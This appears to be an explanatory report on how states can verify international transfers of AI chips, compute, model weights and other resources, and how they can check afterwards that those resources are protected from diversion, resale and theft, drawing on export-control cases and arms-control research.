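# Verifying transfers of AI resources between states and their protection afterwards

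## What states transfer when they share AI resources, and why

States share AI resources when a sending state gives, lends or sells a receiving state something that helps it build or use artificial intelligence. The resource may be a shipment of processors, computing time on machines that stay abroad, a finished model, or part of the money that AI companies earn. Private companies hold most of these resources, so the sending state here includes companies that operate under its law, and the receiving state includes the companies and agencies on its territory. Once the two sides agree on terms, each has an interest in checking whether the other keeps them.

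### The resources and who holds them

An AI chip is a processor that performs very many simple calculations at once, as training and running AI models requires. The best known are graphics processing units (GPUs). A data center is a building that houses such chips, often thousands of them, with the power supply, cooling and networking that let them work on a single task. To train a model, a developer adjusts the billions of numbers inside it, called the model weights, until its outputs are good. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model and alter it. Access through an application programming interface (API) transfers much less. The user sends a request over the internet to the provider's data center and receives an answer, while the weights and the hardware stay with the provider.

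Few states have much of any of these resources. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) attributes the scarcity partly to a chip supply chain with several chokepoints, some of them dominated by a single company. ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and Nvidia leads in the design of advanced chips. Cost is another barrier. The paper puts the cost of computing for OpenAI's GPT-4, a 2023 model, at about $78 million and says a single training run could cost $1 billion by 2027. In *Geopolitics of AI*, the research group Epoch AI estimates from customs records that 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. Epoch AI also found that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned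 71% of the world total at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024.

Money alone would not quickly give most states an AI data center. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judge that most states could not build one for several years, even just to run models rather than train them, because of the energy, engineering and institutions it requires.

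### What can change hands

Harack and colleagues sort transferable resources into inputs for developing AI, access to finished systems, and the benefits AI produces. They put agreements to share knowledge, such as research results or information about risks, in a separate category. The table lists the resources by what each side has after the deal.

| Resource | What the receiving state gets | What the sending state keeps |
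|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Hardware for its own data centers | No physical control |
| Remote computing time | Use of chips located abroad | The chips and the building |
| Finished models | A copy of the weights | Its own copy |
| API access | A model's answers | The weights and the hardware |
| Training of specialists | People with new skills | Its own expertise |
| Money | Funds for any purpose | No control over spending, unless the deal sets conditions |
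| AI-equipped devices | The devices, or only their services | Ownership, if it deploys them as aid |

The last column largely determines what the sending state can do if the deal goes wrong. A provider can increase, reduce or end access to cloud computing or an API, but it cannot recall a chip from a foreign warehouse, and copied weights are even harder to get back.

The resources also depend on one another. Chips are of limited use to a country without engineers or reliable electricity, and the roughly one third of the world's population without a dependable internet connection gets less value from API access. Dennis and colleagues therefore expect that useful sharing will often involve transferring several resources together. In an early example, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 included a laboratory in Nairobi to support local developers of AI services in their $1 billion digital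 program for Kenya.

### Why states share

The most obvious motive is commercial. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, then its second-best AI chip, to China if the US government received 25% of an unspecified sum. *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) describes how the administration then collected the money as an import tariff, since the chips had to pass through the United States for a security review on their way from Taiwan. Other transfers have no commercial purpose, and many deals combine commercial and non-commercial motives.

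Dennis and colleagues use "benefit sharing" to mean deliberate efforts to widen international access to the gains from AI, and they divide the motives for it into three groups. One is development aid. AI could raise productivity and improve health care or schooling in poor countries, but by default the gains may go first to rich ones, and automation could erode the advantage that many poorer countries now have in labor-intensive work. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues warn in *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (2025) that on current trends billions of people could miss out. The counterargument is that markets may spread the gains without deliberate sharing. Users in more than 150 countries have downloaded openly available models hundreds of millions of times, and prices for API access have fallen steeply.

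Another motive is technological self-determination, a country's ability to develop, adopt and regulate technology according to its own values and interests. A state that runs its hospitals or tax office on foreign AI gives the supplier leverage over it, similar to the leverage oil exporters have over their customers. Sharing chips and skills could reduce that leverage.

The remaining motives are geopolitical, and the sending state expects something in return. It may want allies. China's Global AI Governance Initiative includes shared benefits among its principles, and in 2024 the US State Department announced a partnership with $100 million in pledges for AI access and training in developing countries. The sending state may also want to protect itself, for instance by giving others defensive cyber tools that stop attacks before they cross borders. Or it may offer AI resources to induce other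 states to join a safety agreement, on the model of Atoms for Peace, the 1950s American program that offered civilian nuclear technology abroad.

A related hope is that sharing would calm a race to build the most powerful systems, since a state that can count on part of the benefits has less to fear from coming second. Dennis and colleagues are cautious about this claim. In some models of competition, sharing could intensify the race, because if the shared technology narrows the gap between leader and laggard, the laggard may decide that competing is worthwhile.

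Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, doubt that sharing helps the recipient. They point to global health, where poorer countries have supplied genetic resources for research but usually failed to obtain the resulting products, such as those for pandemics. They expect AI sharing to follow the same course and entrench American and Chinese power. Their historical cases are brief, but their concern matters for verification. A government that wants an ally's protection may accept inspections and a supplier's right to cut it off, but those conditions can defeat the purpose of the deal for a government that wants independence.

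### Sharing benefits and sharing power

How much verification a transfer needs depends heavily on how it affects the balance of power between the two states. *Sharing the AI Windfall* (Justen, 2024) distinguishes benefit-sharing, which leaves the relative power of provider and recipient roughly unchanged, from power-sharing, which shifts it. Development money and monitored access to a model count as benefit-sharing, while the weights of a leading model, offensive military technology or a veto over how the provider deploys its most advanced systems count as power-sharing.

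The distinction is fuzzy, as Justen says, because a very large and irrevocable stream of money would strengthen a recipient as surely as a weapon would. The sending state can also adjust how much a given resource shifts the balance of power. For example, it can offer a model that is one to three generations old or built only for health care, or limit how fast the model runs and how many copies run at once.

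Justen argues that a state may have to share power when its request is too large to be exchanged for benefits alone. For example, if the United States wanted China to stop developing extremely advanced AI, China would have reason to fear that the United States would break its promises once it alone held the technology. Only a share in the power itself might settle that fear. The deals with the most to offer are therefore also those in which a leak would hurt the sending state most.

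### What verification means between states

Harack and colleagues use "verification" to mean any process by which the parties to an agreement can assess whether the others comply. The Prover is the state that tries to show its compliance. The Verifier judges the evidence and may be another state or an international body. One state can be both at once, and in a transfer each side has something to prove to the other.

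Some verification needs no help from the Prover. The naval treaties of the early twentieth century contained no inspection scheme because states thought nobody could build a fleet in secret. Today, satellites and intelligence services can detect a large data center or its power supply, but they reveal far less about what happens on the chips inside. The Verifier therefore depends on cooperative verification for much of what matters in AI, which means that the Prover opens its sites, records or machines to examination. The evidence that reassures the Verifier may also expose military or commercial secrets.

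States accept the drawbacks of verification because the alternative can be no deal at all. If neither side can detect cheating, both may turn down an agreement that would have left them better off, as in the prisoner's dilemma. New ways of verifying missiles helped make possible the 1987 treaty that eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles. Even in principle, though, verification can cover only conduct that leaves evidence, so states can check a promise to keep a chip in a named building but not a promise never to want to misuse it.

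### How a resource escapes the terms of a deal

Diversion means moving a resource to a place, holder or use that the agreement forbids. AI chips were probably diverted to China through Malaysia in 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in those years, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch AI considers this gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled AI chips. Diversion can also happen within a country. In January 2026 a European company paid $1.5 million to settle a US case in which its subsidiary in China had passed chipmaking items to a blacklisted factory, according to Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*, a law firm's review of recent enforcement. If an agreement allows only civilian use, a receiving state that moves chips from a university to a nearby weapons laboratory has also diverted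 them.

Resale is passing on a resource, or access to it, for payment and without the sender's consent. Brokers who sell smuggled AI chips inside China are reselling them. Epoch AI assumes that every successfully smuggled chip is first diverted and then resold, so it can estimate the same trade from either diversions or resales. Outside smuggling, resale can happen without diversion, as when a company sells its API password to a stranger and no object moves.

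Theft differs from both because the permitted holder is a victim. An intruder who breaks into a receiving state's data center and copies a model's weights has stolen them, even if the receiving state honored every term it signed. Justen notes that sharing AI technology can raise this risk by giving thieves more places to attack.

Proliferation is the spread of a capability to more actors, by any route. The standard cautionary example is Atoms for Peace, which shared the benefits of nuclear energy but may have contributed to the spread of nuclear weapons.

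### Export controls

Most of the practical experience with these problems comes from export controls, which are laws that forbid sending certain goods or technology abroad without government permission, usually a license. In the United States, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 covers dual-use items, which have both civilian and military or similar applications. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the rules, maintains a list of controlled items, and sets license requirements according to the reason for the control and the destination. It also keeps the Entity List, which the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* describes as a list of foreign parties involved, or potentially involved, in activities contrary to US interests.

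US export law still applies to a product after its first sale. It covers reexports from one foreign country to another and transfers within a single foreign country. It also applies to foreign-made items that contain more than a minimal share of American content. BIS can change how strictly it reviews license applications, as it did for the H200 chip. Until January 2026, it reviewed applications to sell the H200 to China with a presumption of denial, which some lawyers regard as a ban in practice. It now decides case by case, and an independent laboratory in the United States must first test the chips to confirm that they stay within the permitted technical limits.

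One government imposes an export control on its own, so the foreign buyer has often promised the US government little or nothing. A treaty partner would have stronger reasons to cooperate, but the physical problem of keeping track of a chip abroad is the same. Harack and colleagues consider agreements to transfer AI resources about as verifiable as earlier deals over comparably sensitive technology, such as civilian nuclear energy. Their one political condition is that the sending state must find the remaining risk of misuse tolerable. They divide verification into establishing that the agreed resource passed from the sending state to the receiving state and establishing that the receiving state has protected it since.

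## How checking a delivery differs from checking what happens afterwards

Arms exporters already make both kinds of check. An importing government may issue a delivery verification certificate, confirming that a shipment of weapons has arrived. Some exporters also visit later to see whether the buyer still has the weapons. SIPRI (2020), a peace research institute in Stockholm, describes both practices. Bromley, Héau and Maletta (2022) define the visits as physical checks that the exporting state makes on the importing state's territory.

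States check goods after delivery much less often than they ask for paperwork. Most European Union countries ask the buyer for an end-user certificate, a promise about who will hold the goods and whether they may be passed on. GRIP (2021), a Belgian peace research group, found that few of those countries check whether the buyer keeps the promise. SIPRI (2021) counted at least eight states, besides the United States, that had carried out one or more inspections abroad.

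Transfer verification means checking that the agreed resource arrived in the agreed quantity and condition. Protection verification means checking afterwards that the resource stays with permitted holders, in permitted places, and is used only in permitted ways. The table compares the two for a shipment of chips.

| | Transfer verification | Protection verification |
|---|---|---|
| Who proves and who judges | The sending state proves, the receiving state judges | The receiving state proves, the sending state judges |
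| Kind of claim | Mostly positive: the promised chips are here | Largely negative: nobody has diverted or resold them |
| Duration | A moment, or a short period of testing | As long as the chips remain valuable |
| Who holds the evidence | The receiving state has the chips, the sending state has the production records | The receiving state has nearly all of it |
| Who gains from hiding something | A sender that delivers too little or tampers with the goods | A receiver that diverts or resells, or a thief |
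| What the parties can undo | Much: the sender can replace the goods or return the money | Little: the chips may be out of reach |

### Who has to prove what

Suppose a sending state has promised 10,000 chips. At delivery, that state is the Prover, and the receiving state counts and tests the chips to judge whether they match the contract. Once the chips are running, the roles swap. The receiving state has to show that it has kept the chips where it promised, and the sending state judges the evidence.

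The sender and recipient do not completely swap the roles of checking and proving after delivery. A sending state also wants to know that its shipment arrived, since a crate that disappears on the way has already been diverted. The arms trade uses delivery certificates for this purpose. A state that sells access to hardware it keeps at home must keep proving throughout the contract that it is providing what it promised.

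The two checks also differ because the first has to show that something exists and the second that something did not happen. Harack and colleagues observe that showing that something exists is usually much easier than showing that it does not. A state can prove that it has an AI capability by demonstrating it. To prove that it lacks one, it has to supply a great deal of evidence, and the Verifier may still suspect a hidden laboratory. Similarly, the holder of 10,000 chips can display them, but it has no comparable way to show that none of them ever did forbidden work.

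Checking a delivery also involves verifying a negative, because the receiving state wants to know that nobody has tampered with the goods. Harack and colleagues cite a nuclear precedent. When the United States considered sharing technology to help Pakistan secure its arsenal, the Pakistani government worried that the devices might let the United States block the use of Pakistan's own weapons. No method available at the time could show whether they would. A buyer of foreign AI chips may have the same worry about a hidden off switch, and counting the chips does not address it.

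According to Harack and colleagues, inspectors have three ways to handle negative claims. They start from declarations, which turn an open-ended question into a list of objects and sites to visit. They look separately for omissions and contradictions in those declarations. They also use the fact that some resources are finite. If the receiving state can account for 9,700 of its 10,000 chips, at most 300 can be missing. Accounting for the original model weights sets no similar limit on how many copies exist elsewhere, because copying leaves the original in place.

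### Years of risk, and who holds the evidence

A delivery check can end once the receiving state accepts the goods, but protection has to hold every year afterwards, and small yearly risks add up. If, for illustration, a shipment had a 5% chance each year of an undetected diversion, the chance of at least one would be about 23% over five years (1 − 0.95⁵) and 40% over ten. With five separate holders, each carrying the same 5% yearly risk, the chance of at least one undetected diversion among them would be 72% over five years. To keep a single holder's five-year risk to 5%, the sending state would need to reduce the yearly risk to about 1%.

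The calculation assumes that the risk stays constant and that one year does not affect the next. Neither is quite true, since smugglers who succeed may try again and inspectors may learn. The 5% is also a guess, because nobody can count undetected diversions. The nearest official figures come from Blue Lantern, the US State Department's monitoring program for defense exports. Under a third of the cases it closed in fiscal year 2025 ended unfavorably, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. These results are not a diversion rate, because the program includes checks made before a license or a shipment.

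Delay makes the problem worse because a violation can continue in the meantime. Harack and colleagues distinguish four steps: the Prover acts, the Prover commits to an account of what it did, the Verifier checks the account, and enforcement follows if necessary. The Verifier wants short gaps between these steps, but the Prover may want long ones because old information is less useful to a spy or an attacker. In practice the gaps have been long. *5G CATS* (2026), a proposal for tracking chips through mobile networks, cites a case that US prosecutors brought in August 2025 over Nvidia chips allegedly shipped to China from October 2022 to July 2025. Investigators had to reconstruct the route from shipping and payment records.

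After delivery, the sending state depends on others for its evidence. The receiving state can examine the goods when they arrive, and from then on it controls the building, the computer logs and the inspectors' visas, so it can decline to help. Swissinfo's *Jordan rebuffs Swiss arms control inspectors* reports that Jordan did this when a Swiss delegation came to inspect weapons that Switzerland had exported the year before. A legal ban does not by itself make these checks possible. US chip controls rely on somebody being able to check users and uses after the sale and detect diversion through third countries, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the controls themselves provide neither ability.

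The consequences of failure also differ. If the wrong chips arrive, the buyer can refuse to pay or demand replacements, and both sides are roughly where they started. If the right chips arrive but are later diverted, the sending state can stop future shipments, but it cannot easily track or reclaim the diverted chips (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*).

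### The trade-off between transparency and security

Even an honest receiving state often has good reasons not to open itself to inspection. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) built a formal model in which one state could arm in secret and another wants to monitor it under an agreement. Greater openness makes the monitor more likely to detect cheating, but it may also reveal things that would help the monitor in a war or an arms race, such as the layout of a base or the weakness of a regime.

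Openness must therefore be high enough to make cheating unattractive, which sets a minimum chance of detection. It must also be low enough that the monitoring state would rather keep the deal than exploit what it has learned, which sets a maximum. A deal is possible only if the minimum is no higher than the maximum. Suppose the monitor needs a 60% chance of detecting a violation, but any inspection with more than a 40% chance would reveal too much. Then no inspection scheme works, even if both states would prefer a deal. A less revealing method could raise the maximum to 70%, and any scheme with a 60% to 70% chance of detection would then work.

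In the model, the minimum amount of monitoring rises when cheating would succeed quickly or greatly shift the balance of power. Coe and Vaynman point out that a limit of one hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because a few hidden weapons matter less when a hundred are allowed. The same reasoning suggests that a sending state can monitor a shipment of ordinary chips less closely than a copy of its best AI model, because leaking the AI model even once could be decisive.

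Iraq is their most striking case. It had suspended its weapons of mass destruction programs by 1996 but kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections, because it believed the United States would use the information to overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspectors could never give enough reassurance, and this contributed to the 2003 war. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) note in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that a Verifier can presume a violation when a state refuses to cooperate, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation. This common rule of thumb gives the Prover a strong reason to cooperate, but the Iraq case suggests that a Verifier who applies it mechanically will sometimes punish a state that has kept its word.

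The trade-off explains only part of arms control. Vaynman's later book, *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), gives weight to domestic politics. The New Books Network summarizes it as arguing that uncertainty from events such as leadership changes can make agreements possible.

Both sides of an AI transfer have information to protect. The receiving state may not want foreigners to know where all its chips are, particularly if its armed forces depend on them, since a list of locations could guide an attack. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* considers the trade-off between verification and secrecy most acute where basic facts such as location or computing capacity could reveal other strategic information. The sending state risks exposure earlier. To prove that its chips contain no hidden mechanism, it might have to let others examine the work of its chip designers and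 factories, and those companies guard their methods closely.

The severity of the trade-off depends partly on the method. Harack and colleagues point to how sensitive the information is, how much irrelevant material a check reveals along with the answer, and what the Verifier already knows from spies and satellites. A check that returned only "compliant" or "not compliant" would mostly avoid the problem. Confidential computing, a feature of recent AI chips, comes close to this for some questions. It lets both sides inspect a program, run it on data that each keeps secret from the other, and see only the result. The UN Scientific Advisory Board cautions that the feature probably cannot withstand every attack a state could mount.

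Such tools are still immature, but Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that physical access, such as inspections of data centers, can often substitute for missing technology. Inspections expose more of the receiving state to outsiders, so a deal confined to commercial data centers, away from military sites, should be considerably easier to verify than one that lets the chips go anywhere in the country.

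### Three cases that strain the distinction

Suppose a company in the receiving state buys 5,000 chips, installs them at the declared address, and then rents them over the internet to a firm that the sending state wanted to exclude. The delivery was correct and every chip is still in place, so a location check finds nothing wrong. The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists renting capacity in another jurisdiction as a way around verification that relies on where the hardware is.

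If the terms restrict only the chips' location and owner, the company has not violated them, but if they restrict who may use the chips, it has diverted the chips without moving them. Avellar and Grunewald report that, as of July 2026, US export regulations did not directly cover cloud access, although BIS could make limits on it a condition of a chip license.

Proving that the forbidden firm has not used the chips is also harder than proving that the chips have not been moved. The limited supply of chip-hours helps somewhat. Five thousand chips can supply at most 43.8 million chip-hours in a year, so if declared customers account for 40 million, no more than 3.8 million remain for anyone else. But the forbidden firm may be one of the declared customers under another name. This calculation would not reveal that, so the Verifier also has to know who the customers really are.

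A foreign intelligence service could copy a model even if the receiving state follows every security rule in the agreement. Whether the state obeys a ban on resale or diversion depends on its own conduct, but whether it prevents theft also depends on how capable the thief is.

An agreement can therefore require either good security or no leaks. Good security is easier to verify, because inspectors can examine locks, staff rules and network design. But the sending state wants no leaks, since a leaked model is just as dangerous however careful the receiver was. If the agreement requires no leaks, an honest receiver could end up in breach, and nobody might ever find out. A dishonest receiver could also sell a copy and report a burglary. The sending state would see the same leaked model either way, and only evidence about the receiver's conduct, collected before the loss, could help it tell a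 sale from a theft.

A university might sell its chips to a forbidden buyer after six years, when far better ones are on the market. This is resale without consent, and a good verification system would report it. The sending state may have little reason to care about the chips themselves, but it should still care about the sale if the broker who arranged it could handle newer hardware next. Verification establishes whether somebody broke a rule, while the harm has to be judged separately from the resource's current value. Agreements that let restrictions lapse as chips age would make violations a better indication of harm.

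### Why the sending state has to tolerate some risk

The tolerable-risk condition that Harack and colleagues attach to transfer deals rests on reasons from several parts of their work. Put in order, the argument runs as follows:

1. A transfer requires evidence that the resource arrived and evidence that the receiving state has protected it since.
2. Arrival is mostly a positive claim about known objects, so the parties can usually establish it, though with more difficulty for a trained model than for money.
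3. Protection means that nobody has resold, diverted or stolen the resource, which is a negative claim.
4. Evidence can make a negative claim more credible but not certain. No agreement in history has been perfectly verifiable.
5. More evidence costs more and may expose secrets, so the parties will stop before they reach the highest certainty they could achieve.
6. Some risk of misuse therefore remains, and the sending state has to accept it before it hands the resource over.

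The fourth premise is hard to dispute. The second is weaker than it looks because the buyer worries about tampering. The fifth depends on technology, since a method that revealed only compliance would remove much of the reason to stop early.

On its own, the conclusion risks being empty, because a state that can tolerate the risk of violations can accept any agreement. Two treaties show what it means in practice. States waited decades to conclude the Chemical Weapons Convention, until they had worked out how to verify it. The Biological Weapons Convention has no verification protocol, partly because the great powers thought secret violations were unlikely to threaten them seriously. A state can therefore accept weak evidence of compliance if violations would do it little harm.

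A sending state can compare the value of a deal with the expected loss from diversion. Given the 23% chance of an undetected diversion over five years, a diversion that would do the sender 4 units of harm creates an expected loss of about 0.9 units, so a deal worth 1 unit is just worth making. If the harm would be 10 units, the expected loss rises to 2.3 and the same deal is not worth making. Better checks lower the probability, and sending something less powerful lowers the harm. A government that fears a catastrophe will probably want the deal's value to exceed the expected loss by a much wider margin than this calculation requires.

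Harack and colleagues expect that five years of serious work would make rules about data-center computations verifiable, which they are not today. They expect only marginal improvement for resource transfers, because the danger lies in what the receiving state eventually does with its gains. That seems right for weights and skills, which can leave a monitored building without a trace, but too pessimistic for chips. If a Verifier can one day check what a data center computes, it can check what transferred chips compute there, which should reduce much of the risk of misuse.

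Their condition also covers only the sending state. The receiving state can refuse the deal too, so it must also find some risks tolerable, including hidden defects in the goods and inspectors who learn too much.

### Turning the negative claim into a positive one

One objection to the argument is that the receiving state does not have to prove a negative directly. It can show that 10,000 chips, identified by serial number, are in a particular building today. If the list of chips is complete, this also shows that none has left the country, because a chip cannot be in two places at once. Scher and Thiergart propose essentially this approach, locating AI chips at one point in time and then making sure they remain under monitoring. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight works on international AI agreements, seven of which include a registry of chip locations.

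The objection is stronger for transfers than for most AI agreements. A sending state starts with a complete list because it knows what it shipped, whereas a Verifier monitoring a whole country has to worry about chips made or bought in secret.

The substitution works only if the chips are genuine, the check happens often enough, and the agreement is about location. A 2026 US indictment described by Avellar and Grunewald alleges that three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro staged non-working replicas with serial-number stickers for inspectors, after the real servers had gone to China. Genuine chips can also leave the day after a visit, so the choice of sampling and location methods matters. If the agreement also limits who may use the chips, checking their location is not enough, because the wrong customer could be using a chip that is in the right building.

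Researchers are trying to extend the same approach from location to use. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to check the claim that a computing cluster has run no undeclared work. The Verifier records fingerprints (short codes that would change if the data changed) of all data entering and leaving the data center. Later the Prover shows that its declared work accounts for all of that traffic. The method works only if the recording covers every connection, and it applies only to the cluster being recorded. Baker and colleagues accordingly treat hidden data centers as a separate problem from unexplained activity in known ones.

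The objection fails for model weights because proof that a copy is in the approved data center is no evidence about copies elsewhere. The holder can show that its security makes copying difficult, and perhaps that no suspicious traffic left the building, but it can't rule out a stolen copy by counting what it still has.

### How much detection deterrence needs

Another objection is that verification cannot provide certainty but does not need to, because it only has to make a violator expect to lose more than it gains by cheating. If a violator gains G when undetected and loses P when detected, this happens once the chance of detection exceeds G / (G + P). The chance of detection must therefore exceed 20% if the penalty is four times the gain, and 80% if the penalty is a quarter of the gain.

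Coe and Vaynman similarly find in their model that, where openness does not harm security, some level of imperfect monitoring is always enough to support a deal. Avellar and Grunewald argue that imperfect checks can also be worthwhile in export enforcement if they make evasion more expensive.

The threat of penalties can lead a state to allow checks. According to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Sees Surge in Completed End-Use Checks in China* (2023), a US official told a Senate committee that China had not scheduled any American end-use checks in over two years. In October 2022 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that companies it could not check within 60 days might be added to the more restrictive Entity List. It completed more than 90 checks in the seven months before the hearing. This does not show that the threat reduced diversion.

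It is doubtful that there is currently a fair chance of detection. The Commerce Department OIG (2026), the department's internal watchdog, reported that officers perform post-shipment checks on less than 1% of the items exported to China and Hong Kong each year. Low coverage would matter less if officials chose the right shipments to check, but a separate audit concerning Russia and Belarus (Commerce Department OIG, 2026) found weaknesses in how BIS identifies high-risk shipments. Tips, customs data and criminal investigations add to the chance of detection that these checks provide.

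Each shipment of chips gives the Verifier another chance to detect smuggling. A smuggler who faces a 20% chance of detection on each shipment has a 67% chance of getting caught at least once in five shipments. But a thief or dishonest official needs to copy a model only once. Deterrence also works poorly on people whom the penalty cannot reach, such as a foreign intelligence service or a broker who closes one shell company and opens another. The objection is therefore sound for chips held by a government or an established company with future business to lose, but much weaker for weights and very weak for outsiders.

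### What aging changes

Chips lose value as better ones appear, so the sending state may not need to protect them for long. Rules can also loosen over time. The law firm Miller & Chevalier describes one example, the relaxation of US license reviews in January 2026. If a state later permits sales of a chip, an earlier diversion of that chip can look less serious.

Assume the yearly chance of diversion is still 5%, and that diverting the whole shipment in its first year would do 100 units of harm. If the harm stayed constant, the expected loss over five years would be about 23 units. If it fell by a third each year as the shipment aged, the expected loss would be about 12 units, two thirds of it from the first two years. On these assumptions, aging cuts the expected loss by nearly half and gives the sending state reason to concentrate its checks soon after delivery.

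The falling value of chips as they age does not remove the early risk, when chips are most valuable and a smuggler has the most to gain. Old chips also remain useful. An indictment that led to the arrest of a California server dealer in October 2026, cited in *5G CATS*, covers servers with Nvidia's A100, first sold in 2020, alongside the RTX 5090 from 2025. A buyer can also make up for slower chips by using more of them, if it has enough electricity. And anything produced with a diverted chip in its best years, such as a trained model or a weapon design, does not lose value at the same rate as the chip.

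## Showing that the right chips arrived and were not tampered with

A state that receives a shipment of AI chips wants to know whether it got the right number and model, whether anyone altered the chips on the way, and whether they contain a hidden function that would let the sender monitor or disable them. Harack and colleagues expect that answering such questions may require some controls on the chip supply chain, perhaps including a chip registry.

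The four claims need different evidence, partly because different people would be to blame if they were false. A reseller might deliver too few chips or relabel an older model. A smuggler or an intelligence agency might open the crates in transit. A hidden function would most likely come from the designer or the manufacturer, perhaps on its government's orders. The manufacturer's records can therefore help the receiving state count and identify its chips, but they are poor evidence that the chips have no hidden functions.

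| Claim | Main evidence | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The number is right | Shipping and customs records, a count on arrival | Forged papers, or dead units in the boxes |
| The model is genuine | Registry of serial numbers, attestation, performance tests | Copied labels or stolen keys |
| Nothing was altered on the way | Seals, custody records, inspection of opened servers | A small change to hardware in an unexamined unit |
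| There is no hidden function | Disclosure of the design, destruction and imaging of samples | A function that stays inactive in every test |

### Following the paperwork

A chain of custody is a record of everyone who has held the goods between the factory and their final building. Avellar and Grunewald describe how a reviewer could check it for a random sample of chips. The reviewer first compares the export license, purchase order, invoice and buyer's statement of intended use, which should agree on the parties, quantities and destination. Then the reviewer checks that the goods moved as declared, using the carrier's tracking data, the air waybill or bill of lading (the document describing the contents of an air or sea shipment), and the receiving warehouse's logs. If the invoice lists 10,000 chips and the warehouse logged 9,940, 60 went missing between the seller and the warehouse, and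 the tracking data may show where.

The procedure is meant for US export enforcement, but a receiving state could use the same documents. This would be easier with fewer intermediaries, since each one adds records to reconcile. Some customers buy directly from Nvidia or from server makers such as Dell, but many buy from small resellers around the world. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, quoted by Tom's Hardware, complained in 2026 that Amazon tracks its packages better than the industry tracks its most powerful AI hardware.

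Avellar and Grunewald rate the effectiveness of document checks as low because companies can forge papers or obscure their ownership. This matters less at delivery than later, because the receiving state can count the goods itself. The documents mainly help it establish who is responsible for a shortfall. The state should also switch the machines on when it counts them, because a correctly labelled box may contain a server that does not work.

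### Identifying each chip

A chip registry lists each chip's unique identifier and details such as its current owner. A receiving state could look up each serial number to confirm that the manufacturer made that chip and sold it to this buyer. If the same number appears in two places, at least one of the chips has a false label.

Printed numbers are easy to copy, so the registry needs an identifier that is harder to move to another chip. Harack and colleagues mention adhesive glitter as a simple option. The flecks settle in a random pattern. The manufacturer can photograph the pattern at the factory, and the receiving state can check it against the photograph on arrival. This could be enough for a registry that relies on occasional physical inspections.

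A powered-on chip can also identify itself through attestation, a signed statement of its identity and the state of its software. The check has four steps:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip and records a matching public key, which anyone can use to check the chip's signatures.
2. The receiving state sends the chip a random number that it has never used before.
3. The chip signs a message containing that number and a fingerprint of its firmware, the basic software that controls the hardware.
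4. The receiving state checks the signature with the public key and compares the fingerprint with the approved version.

The new random number prevents a cheat from replaying an old answer. Nvidia's H100 already has a suitable key. Software can run the whole exchange, so the receiving state could test every chip in a large shipment rather than a sample.

Attestation is reliable only if the chip's key stays secret. Someone who extracted the key from a genuine chip could make a different device give the same answers. Harack and colleagues note serious open questions about the security of such keys, including those in new Nvidia chips. Baker and colleagues write that most high-performance chips appear to have been developed without important security practices, such as having leading outside experts try to break them. A government with a good laboratory might therefore defeat attestation, although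 attestation should still expose a dishonest reseller.

Performance tests provide evidence that does not depend on the key. The receiving state runs the same calculations on a delivered chip and on a trusted reference chip, then compares their speed, memory and power use. If the reference chip takes 100 seconds and the delivered one takes 250, the delivered chip is probably an older model, damaged or badly configured. The American laboratory tests for H200 exports instead check that a chip is not more powerful than its license allows.

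### Looking for changes made in transit

In August 2025 Reuters reported that US authorities had hidden tracking devices in some shipments of AI servers that they thought smugglers might divert to China. According to Tom's Hardware, the shipments included Dell and Super Micro servers with Nvidia and AMD chips. OODA Loop's *Nvidia*, a short news brief, notes that the sources were anonymous and that Nvidia denied installing secret tracking devices in its products. Both accounts could be true, because officials could have added the trackers after the chips left Nvidia. A buyer who finds such a device cannot easily tell whether it is meant to catch smugglers or to spy on the buyer.

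Seals and special packaging can make tampering difficult or leave visible signs of it, but Harack and colleagues warn that either is very hard to achieve against a state with plenty of time and money. Attestation helps detect changes to the firmware but would not reveal a small transmitter attached to a server's power supply. Inspectors would have to open the server and compare its parts with those of a reference machine to find the transmitter.

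Opening every server takes time, so the receiving state may prefer to inspect a sample. Suppose it picks 300 of 10,000 units at random. If somebody altered 100 units, the sample has about a 95% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). If they altered only one, the chance is 3%. Sampling therefore works well against a supplier who substitutes cheap chips in bulk, since substituting only a few would earn little, but it works badly against a spy, because one altered device inside a group of connected chips might expose much of the data they share.

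Who does the testing matters too. If the receiving state tests the chips alone and reports a defect, the sender may suspect it of damaging or swapping them to get replacements. The receiver, in turn, would have to trust the results of any tests the sender ran alone. The two states could instead test the chips in a facility they control jointly. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data center, possibly in a third country, where nothing normally enters or leaves without both sides' consent. They intend it mainly for checking computations, but it would also suit acceptance tests of a shipment.

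Both teams would examine the seals when the crates arrived. The receiving state would then choose a random sample, so that the sender could not prepare particular units. The teams would switch the machines on, run the tests and take a few apart. Cameras and other sensors could watch the remaining chips until they are installed. Harack and colleagues think work on such a facility could begin immediately, but they say its security problems have no publicly known robust solution.

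### Why nobody can rule out a hidden function

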